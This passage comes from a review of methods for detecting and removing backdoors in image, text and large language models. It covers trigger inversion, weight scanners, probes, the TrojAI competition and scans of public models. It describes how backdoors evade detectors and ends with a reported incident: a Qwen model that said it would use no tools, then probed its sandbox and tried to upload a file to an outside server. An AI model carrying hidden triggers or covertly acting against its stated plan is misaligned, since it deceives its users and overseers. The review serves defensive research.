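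It is less certain that the alternative triggers exploit the backdoor. The search makes a separate change for each image, much as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and such attacks need no backdoor. For clean models, Abad and colleagues report only that the original triggers had no effect. Running the same search on clean models would show how much of the success comes from the backdoor. The similarity in direction is some evidence that the alternative triggers exploit it, but any change that makes the model assign an image to the target class might shift the model's internal values in a similar way.

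If the interpretation is right, a detector doesn't have to reconstruct the attacker's exact trigger, because any change that reaches the same part of the model's internal values is enough to reveal the backdoor.

### Text triggers whose wording varies

Trigger inversion for text usually searches for words that change the model's answer in many texts. PICCOLO and DBS use this approach and work well for fixed words, but such words may not exist when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure. Zeng and colleagues found that inversion could succeed on a few selections of clean texts, but a defender would need to know the trigger to choose them. With a random selection, the chance of finding words that worked on 80% of the texts was below 5%.

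Their own detector, CLIBE, published in 2025, searches the model's weights instead. It collects ordinary texts that the model classifies confidently. For each pair of labels, it makes a small change to the weights in one layer so that the model assigns the second label to a few texts with the first. It then checks how the same change affects other texts with the first label. The idea is that a backdoored model already contains neurons that strongly favour the target label, so a change that activates them should affect nearly all texts similarly.

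To measure this, CLIBE calculates how far the second label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label for each text. It sorts the $N$ results into narrow intervals, with $n_i$ results in interval $i$, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \log \frac{n_i}{N}.$$

A low value means that the model responded similarly to the texts. CLIBE takes the lowest value over all pairs of labels and flags the model if that value is below 2.0. In one example, the value was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

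Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of varying trigger on four datasets and two types of model, BERT and the related RoBERTa. The triggers were a continuation written by a language model, a writing style, and a sentence structure. The table gives the detection rates, averaged over eight groups of 40 backdoored models for each trigger. In every group, each detector flagged at most 10% of clean models.

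| Detector | Machine-written continuation | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| DBS | 68% | 25% | 20% |
| FreeEagle | 43% | 47% | 52% |
| MM-BD | 18% | 15% | 19% |

CLIBE's lowest rate for any group was 75%, while the rates ranged from 0% to 100% for DBS and from 0% to 92.5% for PICCOLO. Neither DBS nor PICCOLO was consistently better than the other. The researchers gave each older detector the threshold that produced its best score but used the same CLIBE threshold for every model, so poorly chosen thresholds don't explain the difference.

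FreeEagle and MM-BD come from image classification and look for a label that stands out from the rest. The text models had only two or four labels, so there was very little to compare. The two detectors failed at least partly for this reason, and their results are weak evidence of whether varying triggers are hard to detect.

CLIBE detected fewer backdoors when the trigger worked only on texts from one class. For BERT models that sorted news into four topics, the detection rate fell from 98% to 75% for triggers based on machine-written continuations, from 98% to 96% for those based on style, and from 85% to 58% for those based on sentence structure. When a model contained two backdoors with different targets, the detection rate was still 89% to 100%. CLIBE flags a model if any pair has a low value, so one label doesn't need to stand out.

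An attacker can make detection harder by poisoning less data, but the attack then succeeds less often. With the least poisoning tested on one dataset, CLIBE's detection rate was 80% and the attack success rate fell from 97% to 85%. The number of label pairs could also become a problem, since it grows from 12 with four labels to 39,800 with 200, although CLIBE saves time by examining only the most promising pairs in full.

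### Fast scanners

Trigger inversion is slow because it runs a separate search for each label. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present a scanner for image models, called DFBScanner, that reads only the weights of the last layer. This layer gives each label $i$ a score

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i,$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the values that the earlier layers compute from the image. Training on poisoned images tends to change the weights $w_i$ or the constant $b_i$ for the target. The scanner calculates up to 62 simple statistics for each label, such as the average weight, and compares the pattern across labels with that of known clean models.

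In the main comparison, the scanner detected 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of 210 clean ones. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but the false alarm rate rose to 4.2%. The scanner took about a millisecond per model. Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes per model on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues say it takes over 24 hours for models with 200 labels.

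Neural Cleanse detected all 20 backdoored MNIST models, whose triggers were all fixed patches, with no false alarms. On the other three datasets, where the triggers also included blended, warped and input-varying ones, it detected between 53% and 70% of backdoored models. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 45.3%, but its results for the four datasets give 58.3%. BARBIE, another recent detector, detected 87.9% of backdoored models but also flagged 59% of clean ones, so it would be of little use in practice on these models.

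Yu and colleagues chose the scanner's statistics and thresholds using 864 other backdoored models with the same general kinds of attack. They also adjusted the competing detectors, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the high detection rate may not carry over to a new kind of backdoor. The rate also applies only to models with one target. If every label is a target, poisoning may change the weights of all the labels similarly. Comparing the labels only with one another might then miss the change, though comparing the model with known clean models might still reveal it.

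### Detectors and the quiet phase

In the delayed text backdoor of Ding and colleagues, added code hides the trigger words during the quiet phase. Detectors that rely on the model's current outputs or internal values, such as trigger inversion, STRIP and TED, therefore have nothing unusual to find during that phase. Adjusting their thresholds would only produce more false alarms.

A detector that fails during the quiet phase might still succeed once the backdoor is active, because the trigger then always leads to the same label, as trigger inversion and STRIP assume. A researcher who knows the trigger could run the detector before and after activation and report both detection rates. They would need to keep the model loaded between runs, because reloading it would reset the count.

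Some detectors work the same way whether or not the backdoor is active. ONION scores the text with its own language model, so its result is the same in both phases. If it misses the trigger, the words were not unusual enough or the threshold was wrong. CLIBE and the last-layer scanner look for changes that training leaves in the weights, but the counter and the override are in added code, so these detectors could miss the backdoor in either phase.

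## Tests of detectors on language models

Neural Cleanse checks each possible target label in turn, which is practical for a digit classifier with ten labels but not for a chat model. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words and fragments of words, so it has about $32{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{45}$ possible outputs of ten tokens. The target may also be a kind of behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, that the model can express in many ways.

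The trigger is also harder to find. In a conversation, it may depend on an earlier message, the model's previous answer or the number of turns, so a detector that reads only the latest message can miss it.

Trigger inversion for images makes small, gradual changes to pixels, but text changes a whole token at a time. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the search's objective fluctuates so much in language models that the search doesn't converge. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that many ordinary words also sway models that have no backdoor. For example, the word "magnificent" pushes a film review towards a positive verdict, so a search for words with that effect will find it in a clean model.

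### Searching for a fixed output

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It assumes that the target is always the same text, and that its first token is enough to make a backdoored model produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and extends it with tokens that are likely after many different prompts. For a possible next token $w$, the average probability is

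$$\bar{p}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(w \mid x_i, v_1, \ldots, v_j),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are ordinary prompts and $v_1, \ldots, v_j$ is the answer so far. Suppose an answer starts with "Visit". A clean model's next words depend on the question, but a model with a backdoor that advertises one shop may name that shop every time. For Llama-2, BAIT has 32,000 starting points to try instead of $10^{45}$ complete texts.

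*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. Guessing would give 0.5. The other methods were at some disadvantage because the researchers had to adapt them to search for a trigger and a target together.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, describes two of the attacks used in these tests. One used a single word or phrase as the trigger, and the other required two triggers to occur together, in either order. In both attacks, the target was a fixed sentence that could not be switched.

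BAIT did worse on backdoors that were further from its assumptions. In *MetaBackdoor*, where the length of the input activates the backdoor, BAIT found either no meaningful target or an unrelated text, and it flagged none of the models, backdoored or clean. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT also missed a backdoor with a fixed trigger and varying harmful answers, probably because BAIT searches for one constant output, but it tested only one model.

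### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) relies on models memorising poisoned examples. A model may repeat parts of these examples when it generates text without a prompt, so the scanner collects such text and searches it for the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. If that is the true rate, a defender needs about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text, and then has to recognise it. The paper's scoring method ranked the related text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The related text would not have activated the backdoor, because it mentioned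 the franchise without the obsessive tone.

This tested the scanner's first step on one backdoor, whose trigger was based on meaning. Such a trigger has no fixed wording for the model to memorise, so the result is weak evidence about triggers that are fixed phrases. The test didn't include triggers with cues in separate turns.

A defender who knows the attacker's goal can search more directly. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this knowledge is essential, because every language model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, a request to answer in Spanish reliably changes the output but is not an attack. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and gave the defender the weights and the attacker's goal but not the training data.

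One method tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers by adding each one to harmful requests and recording whether the model complied. The planted trigger scored highly in most models, but so did many other tokens. In a version of Qwen3, the trigger ranked in the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general, so a token that worked was not necessarily the planted trigger.

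Prompt optimisation, which gradually improves a string until the model complies, recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal refusal signal found better ways to make the model comply, but also recovered the trigger in 0% of cases. A third method, which measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases when combined with the refusal signal.

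These results concern single tokens and triggers based on meaning. Hughes and colleagues report no test of a scan for two cues in a set order, which would have to cover 144 million pairs of the same 12,000 tokens.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper about this benchmark, concludes that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. The poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned models by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. However, Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoors as naive, and a more careful attacker might avoid such side effects.

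Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the harmful action, and looked for triggers that depend on meaning. They first found a change to the model's internal values that caused the action without the trigger. They then compared this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal values into many features, some of which people can interpret. If the change resembles a feature for a particular year, that year may be the trigger. The method recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

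### Reading and changing internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that reads a model's internal values while it works. Steering changes those values. If $h$ is the list of values at some layer and $d$ is a direction, the two operations are

$$s = d \cdot h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The probe's score $s$ measures how far the values lie along $d$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly steering shifts them. A defender can use a probe to raise an alarm, or steering to try to stop the behaviour.

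Anthropic reported success with probes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a follow-up to the experiments of Hubinger and colleagues. The models in those experiments respond to a condition stated in the prompt, such as the year, so the result doesn't cover cues that build up over several turns.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried the second approach on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but it switched the backdoors off no better than random directions did. They needed this comparison because a hard enough push in any direction disrupts a model, so a drop in the attack success rate alone would not show that the direction was related to the backdoor. No single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking the models.

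A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Their summary gives no separate results for sequence triggers, switchable targets or staged behaviour.

A direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it, so the failure of steering doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this with models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the language. Other features did control the language, and removing them could suppress the switch.

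The answer-side backdoor of Zhang and colleagues would probably be hard to detect with a probe. The trigger word usually weakened the model's refusal signal, but the average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9, and they could see the drop because they had a matching conversation without the trigger. A monitor in a deployed system would have no such conversation for comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured the signal to explain the backdoor and did not test it as a detector. Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of the refusal direction in clean and backdoored models and found the difference too small to use.

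### Comparing and inspecting weights

A defender who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights to choose directions in the model's internal activity, then monitors activity along them. The method needs no examples of the trigger. At best, it stopped 100% of backdoor attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs.

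Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with the same neurons in the original. They looked at which texts activate each neuron and what it contributes to the output. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in test models, including some with planted backdoors.

A defender may also be able to detect a new backdoor without the original model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues studied backdoors that an attacker creates by editing a few neurons directly, without training. An AI agent built a detector that flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the result as evidence that frontier agents can identify abnormal edits.

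The false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a site that scans many models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models contain such an edit. The detector would flag about 9 of them and 969 of the others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An alarm could still be a good reason to examine a model more closely, such as by comparing it with the original. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas these edits change a few weights a lot.

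The detector's results are for direct edits, each of which makes the model produce a fixed, short command after a trigger, so they are limited evidence about other backdoors. When an attacker poisons training data, ordinary training creates the backdoor and may spread the changes over many weights.

These methods can examine the weights without first reaching the right turn of a conversation, which would be an advantage against a delayed backdoor. But there seems to be no published test of them on sequence triggers, switchable targets or staged behaviour. They also can't find code outside the model, such as the controller in the staged backdoor of Imu and colleagues.

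### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Tong and colleagues designed decayed contrastive decoding specifically to defend against triggers split over two turns. It is meant to stop the harmful answer by changing how the model chooses each token, but it doesn't detect whether there is a backdoor.

A language model processes text in layers, and software can convert the values at an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. The defence picks one of the last eight layers, the one whose prediction differs most from the final one, and subtracts its prediction. In the version that the paper describes in words, a possible token $w$ at position $t$ gets the score

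$$\log q_N(w) - \lambda_t \log q_M(w).$$

Here $q_N$ is the final layer's probability, $q_M$ is the intermediate layer's, and $\lambda_t$ shrinks as the answer gets longer. The formula printed in the paper puts $\lambda_t$ where it cancels out of the subtraction, although it still affects which tokens the model may choose.

Suppose the final layer gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 90% and the first word of a normal answer 5%, while the intermediate layer gives them 98% and 1%. At full strength, subtraction gives the refusal a score of $0.90/0.98 = 0.92$ and the normal answer a score of $0.05/0.01 = 5$, so the model answers normally. This works only if the intermediate layer already favours the refusal. If the refusal appeared only in later layers, subtraction would strengthen it. Tong and colleagues warn that subtracting too early a layer may not remove the backdoor completely.

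The correction is strongest at the beginning because the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. Once the model has begun a normal answer, it tends to continue, and prolonging the correction would make the text worse.

The researchers compared their defence with ONION, which removes words that don't fit, and BKI, which removes words that have a large effect on the model's internal values. The table gives the remaining attack success rates, and each range covers three amounts of poisoned data.

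| Model and type of cue | No defence | ONION | BKI | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare words | 96–99% | 1–2% | 96–99% | 10–30% |
| Mistral, names | 85–98% | 50–55% | 90–99% | 12–32% |
| Mistral, searched strings | 79–99.7% | 0–12% | 79–99.6% | 0.35–2.5% |
| Llama-3, rare words | 75–99.7% | 7–71% | 75–99% | 11–17% |
| Llama-3, names | 63–90% | 46–55% | 63–85% | 3–7% |
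| Llama-3, searched strings | 65–85% | 27–31% | 64–85% | 11–19% |

The 0.35% in the paper's abstract is the best result, and the worst is 31.5%. The new defence always did better than BKI, but ONION did better than the new defence in 6 of the 18 tests, including all three with rare words on Mistral. Splitting a trigger over two messages doesn't make its words less odd, so ONION can still remove them one at a time. BKI fails because each cue has little effect on its own.

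The new defence needs little extra computation, since the model computes the intermediate values anyway. ONION and BKI need an extra model run for every word they check. Tong and colleagues found that cleaning the training data with these two methods would take about six times as long as the fine-tuning, so they applied both only to the test conversations.

Answers got slightly worse under the defence. The paper calls the loss marginal, but supports this by comparing Llama-3 under the defence with Mistral, which is weak evidence of how much the defence harmed either model. The target was always the same refusal, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer was similar enough to that refusal. They did not test switchable targets, staged behaviour or answers that begin well and go wrong later.

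### Existing defences and conversation backdoors

Lu and colleagues built a backdoor that counts conversation turns, and Zhang and colleagues built one that responds to a word in the model's own answer. Both groups tried defences designed for ordinary text triggers. Back-translation translates the user's message into another language and back to remove unusual wording. RAP checks how the model reacts to a small change in the input. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, and pruning removes some of them.

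| Defence | Attack success, turn number | Attack success, word in earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–99% | 84–100% |
| ONION | 95–99.8% | 84–100% |
| Back-translation | 95–99.6% | 71–100% |
| RAP | Not tested | 82–100% |
| Quantization | 87–99% | 74–100% |
| Pruning | 52% (Llama-2 only) | Not tested |

The first three defences look for unusual text in the user's messages or try to disrupt it. These attacks can work without such text, so the defences had little to remove. Pruning had more effect, but it also cut Llama-2's score on the MMLU exam questions from 46% to 35%.

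The last column counts only conversations in which the trigger word appeared, which can hide part of a defence's effect. In one version of Mistral, quantization reduced the share of conversations with the word from 41% to 10%, so the whole attack would have worked only a quarter as often, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The other two versions showed no comparable drop, so this one may be due to chance. Some samples were also small. For one version of DeepSeek-R1, back-translation appeared to lower the success rate from 96% to 74%, but the second figure is 29 of only 39 conversations.

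STRIP, which measures how uncertain a model becomes when a defender mixes other text into the input, did somewhat better against the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. Mixing in text lengthens the input, which can itself activate the backdoor. STRIP detected the backdoor when the mixed inputs reliably passed the required length, but when the backdoor responded only to a narrow range of lengths, STRIP's results were close to those for a clean model.

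### Testing longer behaviour

Testing whole conversations would let a defender meet trigger conditions that depend on earlier turns, but it leaves fewer resources for trying different topics. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, conversations long enough to activate the backdoor averaged between 1,842 and 3,885 tokens. A budget of a million input tokens would cover about 540 conversations at the lower average or 260 at the higher. ONION would have to run its scoring model roughly once for every word in each conversation.

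Testers can save time by writing conversations in advance, but the answers they write for the model may lack the word that activates Zhang and colleagues' backdoor. To find such triggers, testers also need conversations in which the model generates every answer.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer could reveal a staged backdoor earlier. The models of Imu and colleagues omitted a necessary step at stage 2 and reasoned incorrectly at stage 3, but most of their answers stayed correct until stage 4. Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence from 2025, checks whether a model's reasoning conflicts with its answer and needs no access to the weights. This check can miss problems, because a missing step may not contradict a correct answer and faulty reasoning can agree with a wrong one. A reviewer therefore has to judge each step, which takes far longer than comparing an answer with a key. A second model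 could do this faster, but it would also make mistakes.

The final answers need checking as well as the reasoning. Imu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MirageBackdoor, that steers the model towards a wrong answer while its reasoning still looks sound.

To test a staged backdoor with an outside controller, the tester has to run the complete system, because the model file alone doesn't advance through the stages. Recording the exact text that reaches the model would also help, because comparing it with the visible conversation would expose the controller's hidden markers. The markers are also new entries in the model's vocabulary, so comparing that vocabulary with the original model's could reveal them with less effort.

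Repeated sessions matter when testing agents that keep notes, because a backdoor like the one in EVOLVATTACK rarely works until the agent has built up some memory. If memory carries over between interactions, the tester has to run them in order. At 30 seconds each, a series of 100 takes 50 minutes, however many computers are available. The tester can run several series at once, or save the memory at intervals and try different inputs from each saved copy.

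## Competitions, surveys, scans of published models and reported incidents

In most of the detection experiments so far, the researchers who tested a detector also chose the backdoors. The American TrojAI programme gave these two jobs to different people. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final report.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

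IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. Its detectors were for users who receive a trained model and can't check how it was trained. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into 27 sets.

In each detection round, NIST published some labelled models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection. For each model, the program returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. The teams couldn't inspect the hidden models by hand, but they could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours and gradually tune it to the hidden test. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to measure how much this tuning had helped.

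At first, NIST ranked the detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability $p$ to a model having a backdoor, its penalty is $-\ln p$ when the model has one and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. Suppose a detector judges ten models and is right about nine with 99% confidence but wrong about the other with 99.9% confidence. Its average penalty is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence and learned to avoid extreme probabilities. NIST later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

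The rounds also became harder because NIST released fewer and fewer practice models. In some later rounds, teams got just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

### Triggers and targets in the competition

The programme began with image classifiers and later added other kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Number of models | Triggers | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | Coloured shapes, colour filters | Wrong label |
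| Object detectors | 918 | Plain or textured shapes | Missed, misplaced or mislabelled objects |
| Text models for single tasks | 6,882 | Words and phrases | Wrong answer |
| Large language models | 194 | Words and phrases | Fixed reply or added advertisement |
| Security classifiers | 2,568 | Altered file features or bytes | Wrong label for a file or network traffic |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 1,912 | Altered observations, patterns in the surroundings | Pursuit of the wrong goal |

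Large language models made up only 1% of the total, so the competition provides much more evidence about small classifiers than about chatbots.

Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. During training, the organisers also put triggers on images where they were not supposed to work and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the condition as well as the trigger's shape.

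In the image rounds, a model could contain up to four triggers, each with its own source class and target. In some models, two triggers applied to the same class, so an attacker could choose between two wrong labels by using a different trigger for each, such as a red shape or a blue one. The mappings that Reese and colleagues describe do not include the next-class rule.

None of the rounds they describe had a trigger made of several inputs in a required order. The reinforcement learning rounds came closest. In one, the agent saw an object in a room, went down a corridor and had to turn towards a matching object at the end. A certain pattern of wall colours made it choose the other object. The pattern was out of sight by the time the agent chose, so it had to remember the pattern, much like the earlier grid-world agent that saw a patch for one step. NIST's partners thought memory might make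 detection harder, but only 144 of the 19,264 models were of this type.

In another round, the trigger was the movement of other objects that flanked or followed a simulated vehicle. This resembles the backdoors that respond to an opponent's behaviour, but the objects kept a consistent position relative to the vehicle, so a single sensor reading might have been enough to recognise the pattern.

The programme left out backdoors built into a model's architecture, because a buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one. It therefore has no results for the delayed text backdoor, whose counter is in added code.

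### Results and lessons from TrojAI

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for the larger models in later rounds. Methods that analyzed only the weights were much faster. They worked best on small models when the team had clean models for comparison, and worse on large models, where the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint.

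How the organisers trained the models also affected these results. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, so even two clean ones end up with very different weights. Fine-tuned copies of one published model have similar weights, so a planted change stands out more. Weight analysis therefore did better on fine-tuned models, and trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The organisers fine-tuned all the large language models because training them from scratch would have cost too much.

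A detector's performance could vary a lot within a single task. While preparing a round on classifiers that identify malicious Android apps, the organisers tested several existing backdoor detectors. The best had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one kind of trigger.

The first round with large language models was too easy. The target was a fixed reply, and a model given the first word of the trigger often completed the rest. This supports the idea behind Microsoft's scanner that models memorise poisoned examples, at least when the trigger has a fixed wording. In the next version, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It made up advertisements that were not in its training data, so the wording of the target varied, although the behaviour stayed the same.

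In the last year, the teams also tried to remove backdoors. NIST scored them by "fidelity", which rewards a lower attack success rate $A$ and penalises a loss of general ability $M$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}}.$$

For language models, $M$ is the score on the MMLU exam questions. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, its fidelity is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A perfect repair would score 1. In a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best of seven entries scored 0.52, and NIST's own example entry came third with 0.45. Two entries reduced the MMLU score to 25% or less, which is no better than guessing among four options.

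A detector that worked for images usually needed a lot of extra work before it could handle text, and completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Models also learn "natural trojans", mistaken shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. During the competition, many false alarms came from ordinary errors in clean models.

Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis", partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The warning is reasonable given the experiments with conversation backdoors, but it doesn't come from the results of the competition, whose text triggers were words and phrases.

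### What defence papers usually test

The organisers of a competition can choose its mix of backdoors, but in published research each team chooses its own, and many choose the same few. Abad and colleagues collected defence papers published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025 and added two popular older defences, for a total of 183 papers.

The two most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the image. Both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021. Most triggers were visible patterns, and the review mentions only one generated separately for each input. That count may cover only the most common attacks, because the CLIBE paper, which appeared at one of the nine conferences, tested three kinds of varying text trigger.

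CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and about 20% on the full ImageNet collection with 1,000 classes. According to the review's conclusion, 73% used only CIFAR-10 or MNIST, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

Abad and colleagues did not count how many papers used one target and how many used several. The skew towards fixed targets is therefore an inference from the popularity of BadNets and Blended, which researchers normally use with a single target. Any particular paper may have used several, as Gu and colleagues themselves did when they also tried BadNets with the next-class rule. The skew matters because a defence that works against one target can fail against several, as in the All-to-X experiments.

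About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Earlier surveys would not have revealed most of these gaps, because they mainly sorted attacks and defences into types. BackdoorBench, an earlier project that compared defences under the same conditions, covered 12 methods.

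Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 16 defences against five attacks. On ImageNet, only Metasift kept the attack success rate at 1% or less while preserving useful clean accuracy, between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced the models' clean accuracy to about 12% on average, which would make them useless. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

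The tests used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results. Still, a good result on one small dataset, or against a single fixed-target attack, is weak evidence of how a defence will perform elsewhere.

### Scans of public text models

Scans of public models can find backdoors that nobody has announced, whereas laboratory tests measure how well a detector finds backdoors planted for the test. Zeng and colleagues used CLIBE, their weight-based detector, to scan 49 popular text models on Hugging Face. It flagged one model. The researchers consider this model very likely to contain a backdoor with a varying trigger, and they sent Hugging Face evidence of its behaviour.

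One alarm among 49 models is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own. CLIBE sometimes flagged clean models in laboratory tests, and even a 2% false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm on average in a scan of 49 clean models. Evidence from the flagged model's behaviour therefore matters more than the flag.

A flag from such a detector shows that the model has the trace the detector measures, but a natural trojan or an unusual training set can leave the same trace. To make a stronger case, an investigator would have to find a trigger, show that it works on new texts, and show that it doesn't work on similar models from other sources. Even then, the investigator couldn't tell from the model alone whether somebody planted the rule or the model picked it up from carelessly prepared data, though the training data or the publisher's records might show which.

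The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, because CLIBE missed some of the planted backdoors in the laboratory. CLIBE also examines how a model classifies one text at a time, so the lack of a flag on the other 48 models is no evidence about sequence triggers. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

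### A scan for leaks between users

Küchler and colleagues searched public models for leaks between users whose inputs are processed in the same batch. Their check examines the model's computation graph and doesn't require guessing a trigger.

The check gives each user in the batch a number. For every value in the computation, it records the lowest number $a$ and the highest number $b$ among the users whose inputs could have affected that value. When the model combines two values, it combines their records too:

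$$(a_1, b_1) \star (a_2, b_2) = (\min(a_1, a_2), \max(b_1, b_2)).$$

A value that depends only on user 2 has the record (2, 2). Combining it with a value from user 5 gives (2, 5), where the numbers differ because the two users' data have mixed. The model's weights belong to no user, so they have the record $(+\infty, -\infty)$, which leaves any other record unchanged. No later step can hide mixing, because the lowest number can only fall and the highest can only rise. If every part of user 2's answer still has the record (2, 2) at the end, no other user's input can have affected it, a property called non-interference.

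The researchers applied the check to 1,680 model files from 519 collections on Hugging Face. The check proved that 361 files keep users separate and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result, which could happen, for example, if a file didn't process inputs in batches, its data sizes were not fixed in advance, or it used an operation the check didn't cover. Some files were versions of the same model, so the 269 files with leaks are not 269 independently designed models.

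All the leaks came from dynamic quantization, which in these models rounds numbers to 256 levels between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Suppose one user's values lie between −1 and 1. If the model processes them alone, it rounds them in steps of $2/255 \approx 0.008$. If another user's input adds a value of 10, the range grows to 11 and the steps to $11/255 \approx 0.043$. The first user's values are then rounded more than five times as coarsely, which may slightly change the model's answer to that user.

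This kind of flag is much stronger than one from a statistical detector, because it identifies the exact operation through which information can pass. It doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor or could use the leak to steal data. Küchler and colleagues treat these leaks as unintended and say they may be difficult to exploit.

The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, but each proof applies only to the input sizes tested. A backdoor could be designed to act only at other sizes, so an operator has to check every version in use. The check also assumes that the software around the model works correctly, and it doesn't cover indirect clues such as how long an answer takes.

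Non-interference is a narrow guarantee. A classifier with a *BadNets* backdoor could pass, because the trigger and the wrong answer belong to the same user. A chatbot with a backdoor triggered by an earlier turn of the same conversation could pass for the same reason. The proof also would not cover a counter hidden in the framework, because the counter would be outside the model file.

### The Qwen upload attempt

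In October 2026, a widely used Qwen3.8 language model from Alibaba, running in a closed test system, tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage server in Beijing. Just before that, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The behavior looked like a backdoor to many people. The Canadian AI company Cohere published the first-hand account, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, on 26 October.

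AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), it instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools were available, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string that contained nothing secret. The upload failed because the test system had no internet connection.

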